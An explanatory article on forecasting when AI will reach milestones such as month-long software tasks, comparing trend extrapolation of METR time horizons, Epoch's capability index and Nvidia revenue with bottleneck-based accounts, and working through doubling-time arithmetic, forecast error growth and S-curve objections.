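# Trend lines, separate research efforts and bottlenecks in forecasts of AI's arrival

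## What are the two ways of forecasting when AI will arrive?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will be able to do things it cannot do yet. Decisions about safety rules, investment and education policy depend on whether that is three years away or thirty. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline, and what it predicts a milestone. A milestone can be a level of ability or an effect on the economy.

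A forecast of when AI will arrive means very little unless it names a milestone, because the possible milestones can be decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap comes from how the questions were worded, but some reflects real stages. A system with a given ability is built first, and probably exists only inside the company that made it. Firms then adopt it widely, and effects on productivity or jobs appear only after that. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

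Forecasters can estimate in two ways when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to do a software project that would take a skilled person a month. One is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster finds a measure of what AI can do, sees how fast it has risen, and assumes that it will keep rising at that rate. The other is a component account, in which the forecaster lists what such a system needs that current systems lack, then asks who is working on each item and with how many people, how much data and how much computing power.

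### Exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. That length will reach 16 hours in two years and 1,024 hours in five. If it instead grew by one hour every six months, it would reach 11 hours in five years.

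In symbols, a quantity that starts at h₀ and has doubling time T reaches, after time t,

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T)

and taking logarithms gives

log h(t) = log h₀ + (t/T) · log 2

which is the equation of a straight line in t. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000), exponential growth is therefore a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. To extend the trend, the forecaster lays a ruler along the points.

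Few things grow exponentially for ever. An S-curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, then flattens towards a limit, so it is hard to tell from early data alone whether exponential growth will continue.

### Two measures of what AI can do

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

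They put together 170 tasks, nearly all from software and AI research. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers recorded how long the successful attempts took. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

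p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. The estimated time horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

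METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and keeps an updated chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours when METR added it in May 2026. The same day, METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are also for people new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues tried some real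 issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

The time horizons estimated for individual models are rough. Writing for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The growth rate is more reliable, because if the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high together and the rate hardly changes.

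The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers more ground than software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from many benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers. A single benchmark is only useful for a while: early models all fail it, and a year or two later the good ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join the benchmarks up. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best fit the known scores under the rule

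score = σ(α · (C − D))

Progress on any one benchmark follows an S-curve because a score cannot pass 100%, but a model's estimated capability, C, has no such limit. Ho and colleagues did not use dates to estimate C, yet the estimates for the best models still rose in roughly a straight line over time.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, at 162.5. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. This is why the ECI trend is straight on an ordinary axis, while the time-horizon trend is straight only on a logarithmic one.

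### The month-long project as a point on a line

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. A trend extrapolator uses the current horizon and the doubling time to calculate when the horizon will reach 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues did this in 2025, when the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and got a central estimate of mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. The calculation is the same whether the next doubling comes from bigger models, better training or an idea nobody has had yet.

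Joel Becker, a co-author of that paper, defends this way of thinking in *Straight lines on graphs*, a post on his blog, where he writes as joelbkr. He calls AI progress "remarkably regular" and says that most people who now trust the trend lines were suspicious of them until the lines turned out to be more accurate than their own guesses about the future. He concedes that the post illustrates the intuition more than it proves it.

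Becker starts by assuming that AI's different skills improve at similar rates, even though AI is superb at some things and poor at others. There is some support for this in METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than on software tasks, but grew exponentially at similar rates on both. If skills that far apart improve at about the same pace, they probably do so for a shared reason, and a forecaster doesn't need the details of each.

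### The month-long project as a list of problems

A component account starts by listing what a month of real work involves that METR's tasks leave out. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Most month-long human projects involve other people, vague goals, circumstances that change partway through, and no automatic scoring. Some of the work is worthless unless it is right at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon is little evidence of that reliability. For each missing item, the forecaster asks whether anyone has a working method and whether the data, computing power and people exist to develop it. If every item is necessary, the bottleneck is the one that takes longest to develop, and faster progress on the others doesn't remove the delay.

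Kwa and colleagues offer a little evidence that the items do change separately. They reviewed 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's, while giving up too early rose from 8 cases to 16. The samples are tiny and o1 was failing on harder tasks, so the counts are not directly comparable, but o1 rarely repeated failed actions and still often gave up too early.

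Forecasters of this kind disagree about what belongs on the list. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, includes missing ideas. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his position, language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan, and gaining these would require a different design. Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, worries more about inputs. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that AI research depends on data and experimental compute (the computation for research runs whose models nobody releases) as well as on thinking, so progress would soon stall if the thinking multiplied many times over while the data and compute stayed the same.

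Erdil's milestone is the full automation of remote work, which is much further off than a software project. In April 2025, his median estimate was that it was about 20 years away. He also extrapolates, starting from the growth of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, which he assumes will slow. So he disagrees with people who expect AI sooner partly about which trend to extend and whether it will continue at the same rate.

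The weakness of the list is that it depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. The writer can always think of one more thing AI cannot do, and it is hard to know in advance which items a single method will solve together. Becker's story about guesses doing worse than trend lines concerns this sort of judgement.

### Where progress comes from, and what could hold it up

Forecasters who extrapolate trends treat the regularity of the output as the main fact, and particular discoveries as the means by which it comes about. Others start with the discoveries and their inputs, and think a smooth curve needs explaining. Recent evidence gives some support to both approaches. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that training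 had improved by 6 points a year. One new method seems to have more than doubled the slope, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier line. But the scores since then have followed a straight line again.

Becker is wary of a similar explanation for METR's data, where growth also seems to have sped up around 2024. He suspects that the tasks METR can score automatically have become more like the tasks companies train on, which would make progress look faster than it is across AI as a whole. The apparent speedup could also be due to chance, since there are about 20 useful data points.

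Forecasters who extrapolate trends have a good reply to those who list bottlenecks, which is that AI research has always faced obstacles. Researchers kept running into them and getting around them in the years after 2019, so the measured rate of progress already reflects those difficulties. Adding a few years to the forecast to allow for difficulties therefore counts them twice.

That works for difficulties of a kind that has come up before, but not for a slowdown in the growth of computing power, which grew at a steady exponential rate through the whole period METR measured. Because the data include no such slowdown, the trend line cannot show how one would affect the time horizon. Ho and colleagues give the same caution about their own extrapolation of capability scores, which, they write, "doesn't account for the drivers of the trend".

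Economic models fall between the two approaches and include some of those drivers. They treat all of AI research as a few totals, typically computing power, research labour and algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute it takes to reach a given ability). They link these totals with equations such as an idea production function, which relates the rate of new ideas to the resources used in research. These models are more detailed than a single trend line because one total can slow while another keeps growing. They are still much less detailed than a list of projects, because a model with one number for "algorithms" cannot represent that AI writes excellent code but cannot yet work in a team.

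Whitfill, Snodin and the same Joel Becker built a model of this type in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Because compute and the time horizon both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, they conclude that the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, the model puts a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than simply extending the trend line does. Becker has since written that tying all algorithmic progress to compute may be too strong an assumption, and that he now leans towards thinking AI will reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown in compute matters.

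## How does a trend line become an arrival date?

To turn a trend line into a date, a forecaster needs three numbers: the level the measure has reached, the level that counts as arrival, and the doubling time. If the measure stands at h₀ and the threshold is H, the number of doublings still to come is

n = log₂(H / h₀)

and the forecast date lies n · T days ahead, where T is the doubling time in days. The arithmetic takes a minute. Choosing the numbers is harder, and different reasonable choices give dates years apart.

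### From 12 hours to a month of work

One example is the chart of METR's time horizon results on the writer Dror Poleg's website. It plots the running maximum, so a model counts only if it beat every model released before it. Each point is placed at the model's release date, so the line forecasts when the public will get a given ability. The company that built the model will have had that ability for a while by then.

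The forecaster takes the logarithm of each horizon and fits a straight line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time T is one divided by the slope. In January 2026 METR published doubling times of 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

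The calculation starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours. The threshold is METR's work-month of 167 hours. Dividing 167 by 12 gives 13.9, or 2 to the power of 3.8, so reaching the threshold takes 3.8 doublings, which is 338 days at 89 days per doubling. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings from the same starting point.

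| Models used for the slope | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

A work-year is twelve times as long as a work-month, but that is only 3.6 more doublings, so the higher threshold delays arrival by only 10 to 23 months. Two forecasters who both trust the trend line can therefore disagree a lot about how demanding the milestone should be and still name dates fairly close together. The choice of slope matters at least as much, since it moves the arrival date for the work-year threshold by more than two years.

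All of these dates are for tasks like METR's, and an hour on METR's scale is not equivalent to an hour of ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

### How long is a doubling?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months, which has since shortened. They projected that AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month between late 2028 and early 2031. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized this projection, partly because the trend line had very few points on it. Its author added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the post in 2026.

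The complaint was fair at the time, especially about the faster growth since 2024. METR's original suggestion that horizons might now be doubling every three to five months rested on six data points, according to another post, *METR Time Horizons*. By August 2025 there were more data points, and ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. METR's figure in January 2026 was 89 days. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 17.

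METR had also changed the tasks in the meantime. The January figures come from an enlarged suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, on which METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Those figures predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Using a METR results file that runs to April 2026, Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. With those slopes, the work-month dates in the table become January 2028 and June 2027, so the correction hardly affects the slope. It could affect the starting point a little more. For example, lowering a starting horizon by a fifth delays the dates by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

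METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement.

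The recent slope will be more accurate than the long one if progress really did speed up around 2024, but it depends on fewer models, so each one affects it more. Treating all doublings as equal is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

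That counts somewhat against the 89-day slope. Kwa and colleagues measured 18 minutes for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28 minutes for the next, so some of the leading models of 2024 were still in the easy stretch. A line that starts there includes about one doubling that was easy, and the doublings between 12 and 167 hours probably won't be. This is a reason to treat the January 2027 date as the early end of the range.

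### An uncertain starting point

The 12-hour figure is also rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR has often had to guess how long those take a person, and that the best models now pass nearly everything. A work-month is 5.0 doublings away from 5.3 hours but only 1.3 from 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the trend reaches a work-month in November 2027 if it starts from 5.3 hours and in July 2026 if it starts from 66. These dates are further apart than those given by the fastest and slowest slopes.

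Starting from the fitted line at February 2026, instead of from the latest model's own score, reduces this noise because the line averages over many models. It doesn't reduce errors that affect every model at once. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked for such errors in the human times. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, tasks with only a few attempts, and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

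A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the forecast by a tolerable three and a half to eight months, depending on the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might distort the forecast more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. That would understate the best models' horizons more than the older models', so true growth would be faster than measured growth.

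The work-month is also ten times the 16-hour limit of the task suite that METR used through the summer of 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. If a model with a work-month horizon had come out that summer, METR could not have measured that horizon with the suite. Anyone checking the forecast would have needed longer tasks.

### How the error grows with distance

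Suppose the slope and the starting point are both about right. A forecast for four years ahead is still less certain than one for next year, and statisticians can say by how much. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked it out for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. Let y be the logarithm of the cost. They assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

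y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the drift, is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. If an unexpected discovery puts a technology a year ahead of schedule, it stays a year ahead until some other shock happens to cancel the lead. A least-squares line assumes something else:

y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t)

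In this version, each year's deviation from the trend line, e(t), affects only that year's level and doesn't carry over to the next. A forecaster who assumes this will be too confident about distant dates, because under that assumption the effects of lucky and unlucky years never accumulate.

Under the random walk, the forecast for t years ahead is today's level plus t times the estimated drift. The shocks of the coming t years will push the outcome away from that. Variances of independent shocks add, so these contribute tK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. It is an average of m past yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by t multiplies that variance by t². Together:

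error variance = K² · (t + t²/m)

METR's series runs from 2019 to 2026, which gives about seven yearly changes (m = 7). The bracket is 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 one year ahead and 4 + 16/7 = 6.29 four years ahead. The typical error is K times the square root of the bracket, so it grows from 1.07K to 2.51K, a factor of 2.3. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same seven changes, the normalised error variance rises by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), here 1.5, at every distance.

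In an average of yearly changes, the intermediate levels cancel out, leaving the last level minus the first, divided by m. So under this model the drift depends only on the two end points, one of which is the noisy newest measurement.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what followed. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. Using six years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. Good years tended to follow good years, and the model matched the data once it carried 63% of each year's shock over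 into the next.

For a forecaster with seven yearly changes, that carry-over makes little difference to the error one year ahead, which is 1.06K, but it raises the error four years ahead from 2.51K to 3.2K.

Turning this into dates for AI requires a value of K for the time horizon, which can't be estimated well from only seven years of data in which the tasks and methods changed. Two comparisons suggest its rough size. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, had a K of 0.83 in natural logarithms, or 1.2 doublings. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. If her uncertainty was roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, her forecast implies a K of about 0.8 doublings, though by March she thought it was much too conservative.

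If K is one doubling, or 196 days, the standard error is about a year for the work-month forecast of February 2028 and about 21 months for the work-year forecast of January 2030. With errors of this kind, the true date falls more than one standard error from the forecast about a third of the time. These ranges leave out uncertainty about where the line starts and whether METR's tasks are the right ones.

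It is uncertain how far results about costs carry over to AI, partly because Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using each one's complete record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. The test might therefore leave out technologies whose costs fell early but which later stopped improving, and anyone who had extrapolated those early falls would have done badly. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results hold when they change which technologies they include. Progress was also slightly slower on average than long-range forecasts predicted, though the evidence for this is weak for forecasts of up to 11 years.

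Their forecasts got better as they used more past data, up to the longest window they report in detail, 16 yearly changes. If AI behaves like the technologies they studied, the slope since 2019 deserves more weight than the slope since 2024. But an average over many technologies can't show whether AI sped up in 2024, and there is now more evidence that it did than when the suggestion rested on six models.

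### The S-curve objection

Every date so far assumes that growth stays exponential, and the standard objection is that no exponential lasts. Suppose the horizon h follows an S-curve with a ceiling L:

dh/dt = k · h · (1 − h/L)

While h is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. With a ceiling of 120 hours, AI would never reach a work-month. At a horizon of 12 hours, h/L would be a tenth and the bracket would be 0.9, so a doubling that used to take 131 days would take about 146. That change is not much larger than the differences ErnestScribbler got by analysing the same data in other ways. A ceiling that rules out the milestone could therefore be only a few doublings away and still be very hard to detect.

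METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data, partly because small differences in the early points lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. It also sees no sign of growth slowing. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they give little assurance that the next three or four doublings will follow the same trend.

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) answers the objection differently. Alexander agrees that exponentials flatten eventually. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. But he argues that people who expect a curve to flatten tend to expect it right where their data end. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. A team that fitted an S-curve to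 METR's data in early 2026 also predicted the flattening too early, and the next model beat its forecast.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can say when cases will peak. He says someone without such a model should use what he calls Lindy's Law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. His analogy is walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is quite likely if the last was ten minutes ago, but would be an astonishing coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

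The rule has a short derivation. Suppose a trend has lasted a years and will last D years in all. Suppose also that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction already over, u = a/D, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has more than x years left if D is greater than a + x, which is the same as u being less than a/(a + x). Because u is uniform, the probability of that is simply

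P(more than x years left) = a / (a + x)

Alexander counts from 2019, the usual date for the beginning of the scaling era, when companies began to improve language models mainly by making them bigger, so a is 7. The trend then has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting more than two further years and a 22% chance of ending before that. The chance of lasting x more years falls to one half when x equals a, which is where "as long again" comes from. These seven further years are the median of the distribution, though Alexander calls them an average. The mean is infinite. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from about two months to 273 years, so the rule gives a very weak forecast even if its assumption is right.

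The assumption is doubtful in two places, one of which is the starting date. Alexander describes the rule as counting from the last time the trend changed, and by METR's figures the doubling time changed around 2024. Counting from the start of 2024, a is 2.4 years and the chance of a change within two years is 45%. There may have been a later change too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November, which found that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the count starts in October 2025, Alexander's rule would have given a 77% chance, as of May 2026, of another change within two years. Seven years is a defensible choice for a, but other choices can produce almost any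 answer.

Both of those changes were speedups, however. The rule gives the chance that a trend will change shape, but not the direction of the change. The trend could get steeper and bring the arrival date forward, so even when the chance of a change is 77%, the chance of a plateau is lower.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People ask how long a trend will last once it has become impressive, which happens late in its life more often than early. If the chance that anyone is asking rises in proportion to the trend's age, a, the probability of more than x years left is (a/(a + x))². For a trend that is seven years old, this raises the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40%. Nobody knows whether attention to AI follows that pattern, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on assuming a random moment.

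On the slowest slope, the trend reaches the work-month mark in February 2028 and the work-year mark in January 2030. Alexander's version gives a 77% chance that the trend lasts until the first date and a 64% chance that it lasts until the second. If the clock starts in 2024, those chances fall to about 54% and 38%. Adding these risks in full to the random-walk errors would count some of the risk twice, because some of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also changed course, and the errors they measured already include the effects.

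## Which trend should be extrapolated, and to what milestone?

Every date so far has come from extending METR's time horizon. METR's fastest and slowest slopes give dates for a month-long task that are only about a year apart, but extending a different series can give a date decades away.

In April 2025, Erdil argued that people who expected AI to do all remote work within a few years were extrapolating a vague sense of how impressive AI had become, without knowing how impressive it would have to be to do that work. Extrapolating series with a clearer meaning gave later dates. Extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy, for instance, puts the milestone a century or more away. Erdil settled on the revenue of Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI labs and large technology companies.

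### Nvidia's revenue and the world's wages

To get a date from revenue, Erdil needed to know how much revenue would correspond to AI doing all remote work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 46% of US wages go to jobs people can do from home. That comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide, which Erdil cut to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

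Nvidia (2025) reports revenue of $35.1 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2024, or $140 billion annualised. Reaching $20 trillion a year would take 7.2 more doublings. Erdil finds that this would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year. But since early 2023, annualised revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil thinks is clearly too pessimistic. He prefers a projection in which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles, so that revenue reaches $20 trillion in roughly 20 years.

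Erdil's precedent for a slowdown is the dotcom boom. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled about once a year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Erdil counts at most two doublings since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Revenue is still below $10 trillion, a level it would have reached by about 2004 if the 1990s trend had continued.

Erdil gives no derivation for the 30%. It lies between zero, which is exponential growth, and 50%, which is linear growth, since a fixed yearly increase is half as large a percentage once revenue has doubled. He says the exact figure doesn't matter much, because any slowdown at all leads to a forecast of several decades. That is easy to check. If the growth rate falls by a fraction s with each doubling, every doubling takes r = 1/(1 − s) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling time of T₁, n doublings take

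T₁ · (rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)

With a first doubling of one year and 7.2 doublings to go, the results are:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 30% | 28 |
| 40% | 58 |
| 50% | 146 |

The date therefore depends heavily on the assumed slowdown. A mild slowdown of 10% per doubling delays it by only three years. The 30% row gives a longer timeline than Erdil's 20 years, and matching his figure would require the first doubling to take eight or nine months.

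### Two years of results

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The table compares this figure with what each trend line would give, starting from quarterly revenue of $35.1 billion in October 2024.

| Line | Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 |
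|---|---|
| Linear, adding $5 billion to quarterly revenue each quarter | $75 billion |
| Slowing by 30% per doubling, with a first doubling of one year | $114 billion |
| Exponential, reaching $20 trillion a year between April 2032 and April 2033 | $113–132 billion |
| Actual | $115.8 billion |

The linear forecast was much too low. The other two forecasts have hardly had time to diverge, so we can't tell which is right from the level of revenue. The growth rate is more informative. Revenue rose 62% in the year to October 2025 and 103% in the year after, so the doubling time fell from 17 months to just under 12. If growth had slowed as Erdil expected, the doubling time would have risen to about 23 months.

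The latest figure is $463 billion a year, 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. At the past year's growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032. If Erdil's slowdown began now and the next doubling took a year, it would get there around 2040. Nvidia has raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, so it is preparing for more growth. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects $130 billion next quarter, which would be a rise of 12%, compared with 20% in the latest quarter.

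This is early evidence against Erdil's central forecast and for the exponential line, which led him to give full automation within ten years a roughly 30% chance. It is only weak evidence against the dotcom precedent, because Nvidia has completed 1.7 of the 7.2 doublings, while internet revenue completed nearly ten before it slowed.

### Does revenue measure ability?

Nvidia's revenue measures what its customers spend on chips, which depends on what they expect AI to earn. Erdil estimated the whole AI industry's revenue at the time to be in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, several times less than Nvidia's. Most of the Nvidia revenue he extrapolated therefore came from investment in AI that had not yet earned the money back. That revenue could keep rising for a while even if AI stopped improving, or fall because investors lost patience while AI was still improving.

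The $20 trillion threshold is reasonable as an estimate of wages. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. According to its website, as quoted by Fortune, all wages worldwide total around $60 trillion. Erdil's figure is a third of that, compared with the 46% he uses for the US.

But AI might do the same work for much less than people charge. If it did all remote work at a tenth of the price, the threshold would be $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion, which is 3.3 fewer doublings. From October 2024, the exponential line would reach it in about four years instead of seven, and the line that slows by 30% per doubling would reach it in seven instead of 28. Nvidia also receives only part of what customers pay for AI, which lowers the threshold for its own revenue further. On the other hand, if companies buy many chips for work that no person does today, revenue could pass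 $20 trillion while people still do many remote jobs. An error in the threshold is a minor problem for a forecast of exponential growth but a very large one for a forecast of a slowdown, because the last doublings take so long when growth slows.

The date also depends on which company's revenue is extrapolated. In *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Twyman cites a calculation by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who extended the growth of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. On that trend, the revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028, about five times Erdil's threshold and four years before Nvidia's exponential line gets there. As Twyman says, the result is impossible. The trend covered a few months of growth from a small base, and the fitted line could not show when Anthropic would run out of customers.

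### Chips and brains

Erdil also arrives at a date about 20 years away by a second method, which doesn't use revenue trends. He assumes that the first AI able to do all remote work will need at least as much inference compute (the computation used to run models) as the brains of the people it replaces. He then estimates when that much compute will be available.

If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or 10²⁶ per second. Erdil assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴, and AI would perform roughly ten times as many. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to four million brains.

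By this reasoning, though, AI would overtake human brains well before the 20 years are up. Going from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶ in 20 years means doubling every 16 months, and at that rate AI matches all human brains after 15 years. Most people don't do remote work, and if a tenth of the world's population did, AI would match their brains after about ten and a half years. Erdil calls his 20 years a good default rather than a precise crossing point.

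The assumption of parity with the brain matters more than any of these numbers. Erdil defends it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers tend to be best at what people find hard and worst at what evolution has made easy for us. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research of the kind OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder jobs. He also divides the AI industry's revenue by its stock of chips and gets about $10,000 a year for each H100, a standard Nvidia chip. That is close to world output per person, and it had not risen since ChatGPT came out.

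The pattern in speeds is suggestive, but revenue per chip is weak evidence of how much work a chip does. Competition pushes the price of computing towards its cost. A chip could do work that used to cost $100,000 and still bring in only $10,000, if a rival would rent out an identical chip for that price. AI companies can also put their fastest and most capable systems on the few jobs where speed is most valuable. Erdil partly concedes this, but thinks such advantages will matter mainly in the long run, perhaps after AI has automated most of the economy.

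### A line with no known threshold

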